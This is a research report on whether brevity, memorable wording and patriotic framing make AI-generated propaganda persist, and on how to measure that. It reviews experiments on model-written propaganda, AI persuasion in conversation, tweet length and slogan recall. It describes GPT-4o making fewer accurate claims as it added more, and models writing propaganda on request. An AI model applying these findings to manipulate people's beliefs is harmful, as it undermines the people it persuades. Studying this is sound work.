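# Do brevity, memorability and patriotic framing make AI-generated persuasion persist, and how could this be measured?

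## What it means for a message to persist and for a feature to transfer

Jowett and O'Donnell define propaganda as a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" towards the response the propagandist wants, a definition that Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) adopt in *When Agents Persuade*. It depends on the propagandist's purpose, not on whether the content is true, so an accurate statistic can be propaganda, and so can a poster that makes no factual claim. States, political parties and covert influence operations produce propaganda, and since the early 2020s they have been able to use language models to write it.

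A common explanation for why some propaganda lasts is that it is brief, uses memorable wording and appeals to love of country. Testing this explanation, for human writers or for machines, first requires defining what it means for a message to last.

### Memory, belief and circulation

A message can persist in people's memories, in their beliefs or in what they pass on to others, so saying only that a slogan "persisted" is ambiguous. Each kind of persistence needs its own measurement. To measure memory, a researcher shows people the message, waits, and tests whether they recognise or recall it. To measure belief, she asks how far they agree with its claim, once straight after reading and again later, and compares them with people who never saw it. To measure circulation, she counts how often people continue to repeat it.

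Researchers often express persistence as retention, the effect at a later date divided by the immediate effect. If a message raises agreement by 20 percentage points at first and the effect is 8 points a month later, retention is 40%. The ratio can mislead on its own, because a message with a 3-point effect that doesn't fade has 100% retention but a smaller lasting effect than the first message.

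People can remember a claim without believing it. In the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union, the Leave campaign claimed that the country sent the EU £350 million a week, a figure the UK Statistics Authority judged misleading. Two years later, *Brexit misperceptions* (2018), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, reported that among people who had heard of the claim, 42% thought it was true, 36% thought it was false and 22% did not know. Belief also varied closely with political allegiance, from about 65% among Leave supporters of either main party to 20% among Labour supporters of Remain. A single survey cannot show whether hearing the claim changed anyone's mind or whether people accepted it because it suited the side they were already on.

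The campaign had also linked the money to the National Health Service. The pollster Opinium asked about that pledge in April 2017, and What UK Thinks' *Now that the UK is leaving the EU, what is your view* (2017) lists the answers. Of those polled, 27% said they had believed the pledge at the time, and more than half of those (15% of the whole sample) no longer expected it to happen. These answers rely on people's memories of what they believed, which is weaker evidence than asking the same people at both times.

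Haifeng Huang's *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) found a similar split among Chinese university students taking compulsory political education. Only 8% said they studied for the course even somewhat actively. Students who recalled more of the propaganda were no more satisfied with the government than those who recalled less, but they were less willing to take part in dissent. Huang argues that the courses deter dissent by showing the state's strength, since only a strong state can make everyone sit through them.

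Huang (2018), in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, then tested the idea by randomly assigning 598 Chinese internet users to read one of three heavy-handed official messages or none. Reading the propaganda worsened people's opinion of the country and government, but it also lowered their willingness to protest by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a message can fail to improve readers' opinions and still influence their behaviour as intended, which Jowett and O'Donnell's definition allows for. This effect depends on who readers think sent the message, so a covert operation, which hides the sender, can hardly use it.

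Approval of a message is another poor measure of persuasion. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that making people think better of a message does not necessarily change their attitude to its subject.

### Why famous slogans are poor evidence

Studying only the propaganda slogans that people still remember leads to survivorship bias. Suppose a government issues 800 short slogans and 200 long ones during a war, and 5% of each kind are still familiar fifty years later. The survivors will be 40 short slogans and 10 long ones. A historian who collects only these will find that 80% are short and may conclude that brevity helps slogans last, although in this example it had no effect. To test whether brevity helps, the historian would also need to know how many short and long slogans people forgot.

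"Keep Calm and Carry On" is the usual British example, and its history shows how little a slogan's survival can prove. The historian Henry Irving reconstructed that history from the archives in *Keep Calm and Carry On* (2014), on the History of Government blog. Planners at the Ministry of Information, then a shadow body preparing for war, coined the phrase between 27 June and 6 July 1939. The design was wordy and all text partly because the Treasury had refused to pay for a set of more specific posters. The two companion posters carried ten words each. One read "Your Courage, Your Cheerfulness, Your Resolution Will Bring Us Victory", and the other warned that freedom was in peril and urged people to defend it as hard as they could.

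The ministry sent 2.45 million copies of "Keep Calm" to local distribution centres but never officially issued them. The bombing it expected did not come at once, morale reports showed more boredom than panic, and a new director moved the money to the other two posters. Officials also had doubts about the wording, which the civil servant in charge of planning the ministry thought "too commonplace to be inspiring". The companion posters did go up, but they were attacked in Parliament and the press, and the ministry scrapped the commercial campaign after four weeks. In April 1940 it began to pulp its stock of "Keep Calm" to save paper. A few copies seem to have gone up without permission, but most people in wartime Britain never saw one.

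The *Keep Calm and Carry On* poster became famous only after Stuart Manley, a bookseller in Alnwick, found a copy at the bottom of a box of second-hand books in 2000, according to Hunter (2018) in *A sign of the times*, an article for the Australian War Memorial. Talking Humanities' *Keep Calm and Carry On at 75* (2014) dates the find to 2001. Manley wanted to print 50 copies but ordered 500, the printer's minimum, and they sold out within a year. After a newspaper recommended the poster in December 2005, he sold 9,000 in a month. During the financial crisis of 2009 it spread to mugs, T-shirts and parodies.

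Comparing the posters doesn't show that five words work better than ten, because the public of 1939 judged only the ten-word posters. Talking Humanities asks whether the five-word slogan would be as popular now if the ministry had issued it, and nobody can say. Brevity may well have helped it onto mugs, but so may the crown, nostalgia, a lapsed copyright and a recession. The case establishes persistence in circulation, seventy years late and among people the ministry never had in mind, but it gives no evidence that the poster steadied anyone's nerves in the war.

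Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the messages before knowing which ones persisted, and by keeping those that didn't in the sample. A better method is to write versions with and without a feature and randomly assign readers to them.

### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), the text so far is "The study found that", and a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training on trillions of tokens of existing writing, so patterns common in that writing are also common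 in the output.

Picking the token is a separate operation, called sampling. A program that always takes the likeliest token produces dull, repetitive prose, and one that draws strictly by the probabilities picks so many oddities from the long tail that the text stops making sense. Most systems therefore adjust the odds with a setting called temperature. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through a toy case in which only three words can follow "The dog chased". The model's raw scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Temperature divides the scores before that step. At a temperature of 0.5, "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at 2 it falls to about 0.50. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46, which its own scores do not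 yield.)

The same numbers serve to define surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. After "The dog chased", "cat" has a surprisal of 0.6 bits, "ball" 2.0 and "car" 3.3. A phrase's surprisal is the sum of its words' surprisals, so longer phrases score higher because of their length, and a researcher who wants to measure unusual wording separately has to divide by the number of words. Surprisal also depends on the model and the context, so a different model would give "car" a different value. Training consists largely of adjusting the model to lower the average surprisal of the text it learns from, and a low temperature makes the model favour low-surprisal words when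 it writes. These are reasons to suspect, but not proof, that models write predictable slogans by default.

A model fresh from this training continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore put it through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning they train it further on examples of good answers. In preference training they have people, or a model standing in for them, judge between answers, and shift the probabilities towards the preferred ones. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the ideal result as a formula:

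π\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β)

After training, the probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows with the reward *r*, a score for how much people like such an answer. The constant β sets how closely training keeps the model to its earlier behavior. If two slogans start out equally likely, one scores one point higher and β is 0.5, the higher-scoring slogan becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other, so the model's output concentrates on what raters prefer.

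Post-training also determines much of what a model will write. Jose and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 for propaganda articles, and their classifier labeled 77% of the results as propaganda. They then retrained the model to prefer neutral versions, and their most effective method cut the share to 10%. Several other models of that period refused the request.

The last factor is the prompt, the text that the user supplies. It is part of the context for every probability the model computes, so an operator can ask for five words, a rhyme or an appeal to patriotism. A feature in model-written text may therefore come from the model's habits or from the operator's instructions, and a study that uses only one prompt cannot show how much each contributed.

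### Early evidence that model-written propaganda persuades

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles, each on a different topic and 151 to 308 words long, from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model, a sentence or two containing the article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic. In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each respondent rated the main claims on four of the six topics without reading an article, then read an article on each of the other two and rated those claims.

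Without an article, 24.4% of people agreed with the claim. Agreement was 43.5% after a GPT-3 article and 47.4% after the original propaganda, so GPT-3's articles produced a rise of 19.1 points, about five-sixths of the 23.0-point rise from the originals. Excluding the two of 18 GPT-3 articles that failed to make the intended point raised agreement to 45.6%, no longer statistically distinguishable from the result for the originals. Editing the prompt into fluent English had a similar effect (46.4%).

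Goldstein and colleagues also report that a propagandist who edited the prompt and kept the best article on each topic would beat the originals, with 52.7% agreement. That figure should be discounted somewhat for another small case of survivorship bias. The "best" article was the one with the highest agreement in the same survey, so its score reflects luck as well as quality.

The GPT-3 study provides solid evidence that a language model could write propaganda that moved opinion nearly as far as propaganda already in use. But GPT-3 is many generations behind the models of late 2026, and newer experiments have tested stronger ones. *Generative propaganda*, for instance, examines a real state-backed website before and after it adopted AI tools. The GPT-3 study used articles, which the researchers chose because models of the time did worse on longer texts, and it did not test slogans. Respondents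 gave their opinion immediately after reading, so the study did not measure how fast the effect decays.

The experiment also did not vary brevity, wording or patriotic appeal. Some of the claims it tested, such as that the United States faked reports of a chemical attack in Syria, conflict with American patriotism, but readers still became more likely to agree with them. Patriotic framing is therefore not necessary for an immediate effect, though it might help an effect last.

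### Use, transfer and detection

To find out whether a feature transfers, a researcher needs human-written and model-written text, each with and without the feature. The feature transfers if it adds as much persistence to the model's text as to the human's. Suppose that a week after reading, people recognise 60% of short human slogans and 50% of long ones, but 70% of short model-written slogans and 69% of long ones. The model's slogans are recognised more often overall, but brevity adds ten points for the human slogans and only one for the model's, so it has barely transferred. A comparison of AI text with human text, which is what most studies report, would not reveal this. A feature may also transfer for memory but not for belief.

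How often models use a feature does not show whether it transfers. Jose and colleagues found that three models, when asked for propaganda, used flag-waving (appeals to strong national or other group feeling) more than human propagandists did. They counted uses of the technique but did not measure its effect on readers. A feature could also be rare in what models write by default and still work well when an operator asks for it.

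Detection is a separate question from persistence and transfer. It concerns whether a feature helps to tell model-written text from human text. If people and models wrote equally short slogans, and brevity helped both equally, transfer would be complete but brevity would not help to detect model-written text. Even if models overuse patriotic language, it may be a poor signal during national holidays and election campaigns, when human writers use it constantly. Jose and colleagues' flag-waving classifier counted a sentence about praying for "our state" after an earthquake.

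## Message length: what brevity gains and how AI persuasion uses length

Advice to be brief can mean making the same point in fewer words or making fewer points. Changing "at this moment in time" to "now" loses nothing, but cutting an article down to its headline removes the evidence. Research on message length looks contradictory mainly because some studies test cutting words and others, in effect, test cutting content.

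Counting which posts do well can't isolate the effect of length. In *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media* (2019), Gligorić, Anderson and West cite a marketing claim that tweets of under 100 characters get 17% more engagement than longer ones, but explain why this is weak evidence. Some topics may attract more sharing and also need fewer words. Better writers may write more concisely. People may also post shorter and more interesting things in a hectic lunch hour than on a sleepless night. To find the effect of length, researchers have to compare versions of the same message.

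### Shortening tweets without changing their meaning

Gligorić and colleagues started with 60 tweets, each exactly 250 characters long. Twitter allowed 280 characters by then, so the authors had probably not squeezed these tweets to fit. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers wrote three comprehension questions about each tweet, covering its most important information.
2. Ninety-nine paid online workers shortened the tweets to eight target lengths, from 211–215 characters down to 36–40, with instructions to keep the meaning.
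3. Other workers tried to answer the questions from the short version alone. If they got one wrong, the researchers discarded that version and had someone else write another. They waived this rule only for the shortest length, where keeping the meaning proved practically impossible.
4. A further 623 workers saw originals beside edited versions and answered the question "Which one do you think will get more retweets?"

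People who shorten a tweet may also correct its spelling, which could make the short version look better regardless of length. The researchers therefore added a ninth version, which workers edited but cut by no more than five characters. This control was needed, because voters preferred the lightly edited version to the original 58% of the time. The experiment used 60 tweets with nine versions of each and collected 50 votes on every pair, for a total of 27,000 votes.

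The versions of 211–215 characters, a cut of about 15%, did best. Shortened tweets beat the lightly edited version up to cuts of 30–40%, which left about 165 characters, and beat the unedited original up to cuts of 60–70%. The comparison with the lightly edited version is the better guide to the effect of brevity because it excludes the benefit of correcting mistakes.

One tweet that shows this pattern said that sharing a secret had allowed the writer to start healing, that addiction is not always easy, and that watching *Buffy* helps in weak moments. A version at 80–90% of the original length won 75% of the votes against the original. A version at 30–40% of the length still won 54%, although it omitted the point that addiction is hard. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge this omission as a failure of their meaning check. The shortest version, "Addiction can heal with shared secrets", reads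 most like a slogan and won only 34%.

In a pilot study, the researchers asked voters for their reasons. Those who chose the short version mentioned conciseness, directness and clarity. Those who chose the original often said it was more informative or complete, more emotional, or more likely to start a discussion. Voters who used social media every day favoured short versions most, and those who read books every day favoured them least. The researchers also reversed the task for a few of the tweets. Without mentioning length, they asked new workers to make the tweets more likely to be retweeted. In most cases the workers shortened them, by a median of 16%.

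Trimming also changed the tone. Words for negative emotions were kept 64% of the time and words for positive emotions 54%, so a length limit may make a message more negative without the writer intending it. In propaganda, this change in tone could matter as much as the length.

This is good evidence that moderate trimming makes a post look more shareable, but the experiment did not measure whether readers remember the post or believe it. Its shortest versions had 36–40 characters, which is longer than most slogans ("Keep Calm and Carry On" has 22). Versions near that length did worse than the originals on average.

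### Why an earlier study found that longer tweets spread further

Tan, Lee and Pang (2014) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The effect of wording on message propagation*. They noticed that people often tweet the same link twice in different words. Both tweets have the same author and roughly the same topic, so a difference in retweets may come from the wording.

A gap in retweets could also come from timing, because followers may ignore the second tweet as old news. To check, the researchers compared 632,000 pairs of identically worded tweets. The two copies got about the same number of retweets if the second followed within 12 hours and the author had more than 5,000 followers, so the researchers kept only differently worded pairs that met those conditions. They then dropped the half with the most similar wording and, from the rest, kept the pairs with the largest gaps in retweets.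 This left 11,404 of 1.77 million pairs.

The more successful tweet in a pair tended to be longer (*p* < 10⁻²⁰) and to contain more nouns, verbs and numbers. Tan and colleagues treat length as a crude measure of how informative a tweet is, and say that adding garbage to a tweet would not bring it more retweets.

Their examples show how much the content of a pair could differ. A CNN account tweeted that Paula Broadwell, a figure in the scandal around General David Petraeus, wanted to return to normal life, and received five retweets. Its longer tweet received 29, but it also reported different news, about photographs she had shared and her family's fight against her portrayal in the media. Longer tweets did not always get more retweets. Of ABC's two tweets about people objecting to shops opening on Thanksgiving, the shorter one got 46 retweets and the longer one 27.

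The study designs explain most of the conflict. Gligorić and colleagues held the content fixed and varied the number of words. Tan and colleagues discarded near-identical pairs, so their longer tweets usually contained more information. Twitter's limit was also 140 characters in 2014, so even the longest tweets in Tan and colleagues' study were shorter than the 165 characters at which trimming stopped helping in the later study by Gligorić and colleagues. Adding a useful detail may help a 90-character tweet even if cutting words helps a 250-character one.

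A third comparison gives a similar result. Before their experiment, Gligorić and colleagues had studied tweets from before and after Twitter raised its 140-character limit in November 2017. Before the change, tweets of almost exactly 140 characters had probably been shortened to fit the limit, and they did slightly better than later tweets of the same length, which probably had not. The simplest explanation of all three results is that content helps a post spread and padding hurts it. Versions of a quotation differ little in content, so this would also explain an older finding, which Tan and colleagues contrast with their own, that shorter versions of popular quotations tend to be more popular.

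The studies also measured success differently. Tan and colleagues counted real retweets, while Gligorić and colleagues collected predictions. When Tan and colleagues tested such predictions by showing 100 of their pairs to online workers, the average worker picked the more retweeted tweet 61% of the time, and the majority verdict of 39 workers was right for 73% of pairs. Those pairs had large gaps in retweets, and telling apart two versions of one tweet with the same content is presumably harder. The exact best length in the 2019 experiment therefore deserves less confidence than its general result.

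### Information density in AI conversations

The largest experiments on AI persuasion have let models write at length. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with 76,977 UK adults recruited between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The positions covered 707 issues. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

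They also randomly assigned the model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to tell stories, use deep canvassing (a patient, non-judgmental exchange about the other person's experiences) or use moral reframing (arguing for a position from values the listener already holds). The information prompt told it to focus on facts and evidence. Conversations moved opinion by 8.34 points under the basic prompt and by 10.60 points, or 27% more, under the information prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

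To explain the difference, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation and called the total its information density. GPT-4o did most of the counting, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Despite its name, the measure doesn't adjust for length, so simply writing more can raise it. A 2,000-word conversation with 20 claims scores higher than a 100-word message with five, although the short message has five times as many claims per word.

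Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. This does not establish that adding claims causes more persuasion, because the researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt can change the tone and structure of a conversation along with its facts. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also uncertain, averaging 0.77 with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

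Another result from the same experiments suggests that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasion. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. On open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points of the increase. The rest must come from which claims the model used, how it presented them, or something else that the selection improved.

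Claims also became less accurate as their number rose. Under the information prompt, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, but the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The inaccuracy itself does not seem to have persuaded people, since one model's persuasiveness did not significantly change when the researchers told it to make up information.

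Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of having a conversation with it. Such static messages are closer to ordinary propaganda. They report a shift of 6.1 points for GPT-4o's message and 6.9 for GPT-4.5's. Conversations with the same models produced shifts that were 2.9 and 3.6 points larger. The static message thus had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, although most people can read 200 words in about a minute. A conversation's larger effect is of little use to a propagandist whose audience will give a message only a minute. The comparison also doesn't isolate length, because a conversation lets the model answer objections.

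### Holding an AI model to human length and speed

A largely overlapping team later tested length more directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which people talked by text with a human persuader or a recent AI model, without being told which. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a chat with an AI model about a neutral subject. They told the AI persuaders to use the information strategy that had worked best in 2025.

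AI was more persuasive than every group of people it was compared with. It led ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament among 1,154 such workers by 5.6, and professional canvassers by 5.9. It also led a group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the policy questions and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the fourth experiment, AI persuaded people to give away an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than canvassers did.

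The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to send each one. AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. To see whether these differences explained the gap, the researchers ran a second experiment. They gave 43 returning debaters about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI and a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They also had the AI models write replies about as long as the debaters' and delayed each reply by about the time a debater would have taken.

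| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI in the same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

(The debaters' deficit is 6.0 points here and 4.6 above because the smaller figure uses the average for AI across all three attitude experiments.)

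Coaching made the debaters write slightly more but did not significantly improve their results. Restricting the AI reduced its lead over the coached debaters to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

Getting the models to write briefly took some work. Told to stay near a target length, some kept overshooting it and others undershooting. The researchers therefore corrected each model's target every day, so that its average over the whole experiment would come out right:

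next target = (51 − *p* × *m*) / (1 − *p*)

Here 51 words is the intended average, *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and *m* is the model's average length so far. If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. Individual replies could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's. An operator who wants slogans of exactly five words would discard any of a different length, which is easier than correcting an average in live conversations.

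In the experiment, length made AI more persuasive, but with steeply diminishing returns. Unrestricted AI used roughly 1,900 words per conversation (294 words in each of 6.5 turns) and moved opinion by about 13.9 points. Restricted AI used about 350 words and moved opinion by about 9.7 points, which is about 70% of the effect with less than a fifth of the words. The experiment is sometimes summed up as showing that AI needs length to persuade, but that overstates the result.

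The restriction also changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much of the 4.2-point loss, if any, came from length. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply could bore people, break their concentration or give them time to think of counterarguments. Separating the effects of length and speed would take two more groups, one receiving short replies immediately and the other receiving long replies after a delay.

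Participants' ratings suggest that content mattered more than how the conversation felt. Under the restriction, their ratings of the argument's strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by between 6 and 7 points. The AI also seemed more human to them. The number of fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

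Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion. It was also a better predictor than the number of words when the researchers put both into one model. They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 is associated with the same gain as going from 20 to 40. On this pattern, the first few claims would produce much of the persuasive effect, so a short message could still persuade. It is unclear why claims help. Each might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a given reader, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

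The number of claims again only partly explains persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The coached debaters must therefore have persuaded people more per claim, whether by choosing claims better, timing them better or through some quality that a count of facts does not measure.

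### What these results mean for slogans

None of the experiments tested a slogan, so they do not show that having few claims or none makes slogans bad propaganda. The shortest persuasive text in either Hackenburg study was the 200-word message, and extending the trend from there to five words would be guesswork.

Slogans and conversations also reach people in different ways. A conversation is meant to persuade one person in one sitting, and these experiments paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues question how many people would choose to have a long, demanding political discussion with an AI model outside a survey. A slogan takes a second to read, and a campaign can show it to the same people hundreds of times, on posters, in speeches and in other people's posts. An experiment that shows each message once therefore captures the full effect of a conversation but gives a slogan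 only a small fraction of its normal exposure.

Reach matters as well as repetition. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025), Ben Tappin argues that messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how strongly they persuade each person. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Suppose 10,000 people have a conversation that moves each of them by 14 points, and two million people see a slogan that moves them by 0.1 points on average. The conversations produce 140,000 points of opinion change in total, and the slogan produces 200,000. The slogan's effect is invented, and the real effect could be zero. But measuring only persuasion per person would miss the slogan's advantage even if it existed.

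Brevity might therefore help a message mainly by making it easier to repeat, display and pass on, even if it makes each exposure less persuasive. A conversation isn't repeated or passed on in this way, and much of its effect fades over the following months. Whether short messages eventually persuade more than conversations depends on whether small effects add up over repeated exposures, which single-exposure experiments cannot show.

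The purpose of the message also matters. The attitude experiments measured whether people agreed with a policy, where facts are relevant. Many wartime slogans tried to keep up morale or to get people to do something they already accepted. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work found information-dense conversations less effective at moving people to political action than at changing their attitudes.

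### Experiments on short AI-written posts

There is little direct evidence on short texts written by language models, and the most useful recent experiments are about charity. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had GPT-4.5 and human writers produce appeals of at most 280 characters for six American cancer charities. Participants saw three posts by the model and three by people on one page, without knowing who wrote them. They then divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

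In the first experiment, with 658 participants, the human writers were students with training in behavioural science. The average GPT-4.5 post received 14.2% of the bonus, and the average human post received 12.7%. In the second, with 642 participants, the human writers were members of the public competing for a $10 prize, and the shares were 13.3% for GPT-4.5 and 10.5% for humans. The differences are small, and the researchers provided the money, but GPT-4.5's posts received more on average in both experiments.

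Length does not explain GPT-4.5's lead, because the model beat the trained writers with shorter posts and the public with longer ones. Its posts averaged 36 words, compared with 38.7 for the trained writers and 30 for the public. Caffier and colleagues did not deliberately vary length, and the two groups of writers differed in skill as well as word count, so the experiments can't show whether a shorter appeal by the same writer would have raised more.

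Within the same character limit, the model still wrote differently, using longer words and a more varied vocabulary, which made its posts harder to read by standard formulas. It also used more positive and more moral language. By contrast, in the 2025 conversations, moral reframing did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. These results do not strictly conflict, because giving a few cents to a cancer charity is a different decision from changing one's mind about a policy, and Caffier and colleagues only counted moral words without testing their effect. Still, strategies that work in a long political conversation may not be best for a short appeal, and vice versa.

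*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) also examines short posts but does not measure persuasion. Participants rate six real posts and 48 AI-altered versions of them for trustworthiness and transparency, then guess which ones AI had altered.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had a model write the same political message as both a slogan and a paragraph, then compared how much each changed people's beliefs. The effect of brevity on AI-written propaganda is therefore still mostly inferred from human-written tweets, 200-word messages and long conversations.

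## Memorability: which wording people remember and how to score it

People remember some messages far better than others of the same length. Researchers have studied whether wording explains the difference, using film lines, advertising slogans and ordinary sentences. Hardly any of this work uses political messages, so applying it to propaganda assumes that people remember party slogans in much the same way as car advertisements.

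### Unusual words in ordinary sentences

A famous film line usually comes from a famous scene, so it is hard to tell how much the wording contributed. *You had me at hello* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues, 2012) gets around this by comparing lines from the same part of the same film. It pairs each line that IMDb users had listed as a memorable quote with an unlisted line that has the same number of words and is spoken nearby by the same character, giving about 2,200 pairs from about 1,000 scripts. Including the unlisted lines avoids survivorship bias.

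To measure how unusual the wording was, the researchers trained three simple language models on newspaper text and calculated how probable each line was under them. Less probable lines have higher surprisal. One model used each word alone, another also used the word before it, and the third used the two words before it. Under each model, the memorable line was the less probable of the two in about 60% of pairs.

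The researchers repeated the exercise with parts of speech, replacing each word with a label such as "noun" or "verb". The memorable lines had sentence patterns no more unusual than the others, and on the simplest measure the memorable line had the more ordinary pattern in 56% of pairs. Memorable lines thus tend to put uncommon words into common sentence patterns.

Memorable lines also depend less on the scene they come from. Among pairs that differed on a given measure, the memorable line had fewer third-person pronouns in 64%, more uses of "a" or "an" in 57% and fewer past-tense verbs in 58%. A line containing "she" is harder to reuse elsewhere because the listener has to know who "she" is.

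Advertising slogans share some features with the memorable lines. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained one model on the memorable lines and another on the rest, then compared the probabilities the two models gave to each of 431 slogans. The model trained on memorable lines gave the higher probability to 56% of the slogans when the models used single words, and to 73% when they used parts of speech.

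These tendencies are weak. A program that combined all the features picked the memorable line in 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. People did better, even with films they had not seen. Six volunteers averaged 78%, and about 11,300 visitors to an online version averaged 72%.

However, the visitors were predicting which lines other people had listed on IMDb. A listing means that somebody thought the line worth quoting, perhaps because the trailer had repeated it. The study did not test anyone's memory, so it is better evidence about what people like to repeat than about what they remember. It also cannot show whether brevity helps, because the researchers matched the lines for length.

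### Longer slogans scored higher on recognition

In *Intel Inside*, Hodges, Estes and Warren (2023) tested memory for slogans. They collected 820 real brand slogans and had 594 American students rate 50 each. After a short unrelated survey, the students took a surprise test in which they saw 100 slogans, half of them new, and said which ones they had rated earlier.

A slogan's recognition score is the percentage of people shown it who recognise it (hits) minus the percentage of people not shown it who say they recognise it (false alarms). If these are 85% and 20%, the slogan scores 65 points. Without the subtraction, a slogan that merely sounds familiar would look memorable.

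The researchers then estimated how each feature of a slogan affected its score with the other features held constant:

- Each extra word added 1.35 points, so a ten-word slogan would score about 7 points more than a five-word one.
- Rare words raised the score. Each unit of word frequency, on a logarithmic scale, lowered it by 7.7 points.
- Concrete words, which name things people can see or touch, raised it by 4.2 points for each point on a concreteness scale.
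- Including the brand's name added 7.3 points.

These features and a fifth, how much the words look like other words, explained 23% of the variation in memory. A repeat with 404 people online gave similar results.

How much people liked a slogan had almost no correlation with whether they remembered it (−0.02). A campaign that picks the slogan a focus group prefers is therefore not selecting for memory.

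Existing slogans that are longer or odder may also differ in other ways, so Hodges and colleagues also tested rewritten slogans. In eight slogans with low recognition scores, they replaced words with rarer, more concrete ones of similar meaning. Toyota's "Get the feeling" became "Snag the sensation". Among 243 students, each of whom saw only one version of any slogan, memory accuracy rose from 62% for the originals to 81% for the new versions, while average liking fell from 4.14 to 3.74 on a seven-point scale. Editing eight other slogans to make them more likeable raised average liking from 3.22 to 4.48 and lowered memory accuracy from 89% to 85%.

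Their explanation is that wording which takes more effort to read gets more attention, so people remember it better, though they enjoy it less. An eye-tracking experiment with 84 students supports the claim about attention. The researchers replaced a word with a harder one in each of ten slogans, for example changing "Echo around the world" to "Echo around the globe", and readers looked longer and more often at the harder word.

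The evidence that rare and concrete words make a phrase memorable is stronger than the evidence that length matters. "Get the feeling" and "Snag the sensation" have three words each, so length can't explain why people remembered the second better. No experiment changed length alone, and the gain of 1.35 points per word comes only from comparing different slogans.

### Recognition, recall and the delay before the test

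Kohli, Thomas and Suri (2013), in *Are You In Good Hands?*, reached the opposite conclusion about length. They asked 220 people to recall slogans and analysed 150 of the slogans. People recalled a slogan better if it was short, if the company had used it for a long time, and if the company had spent heavily on advertising. Rhymes, jingles and complexity made no difference.

One study tested recognition, in which people see a slogan and decide whether they have come across it before, and the other tested recall, in which they have to produce it themselves. An extra word may help recognition by adding a clue but hurt recall by adding something to retrieve. This would reconcile the results, though neither study tested it. The studies also differed in how familiar the slogans were. Kohli's participants had come across them in ordinary life, perhaps hundreds of times, while most of the students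 in the recognition study said they hardly knew the slogans before rating them.

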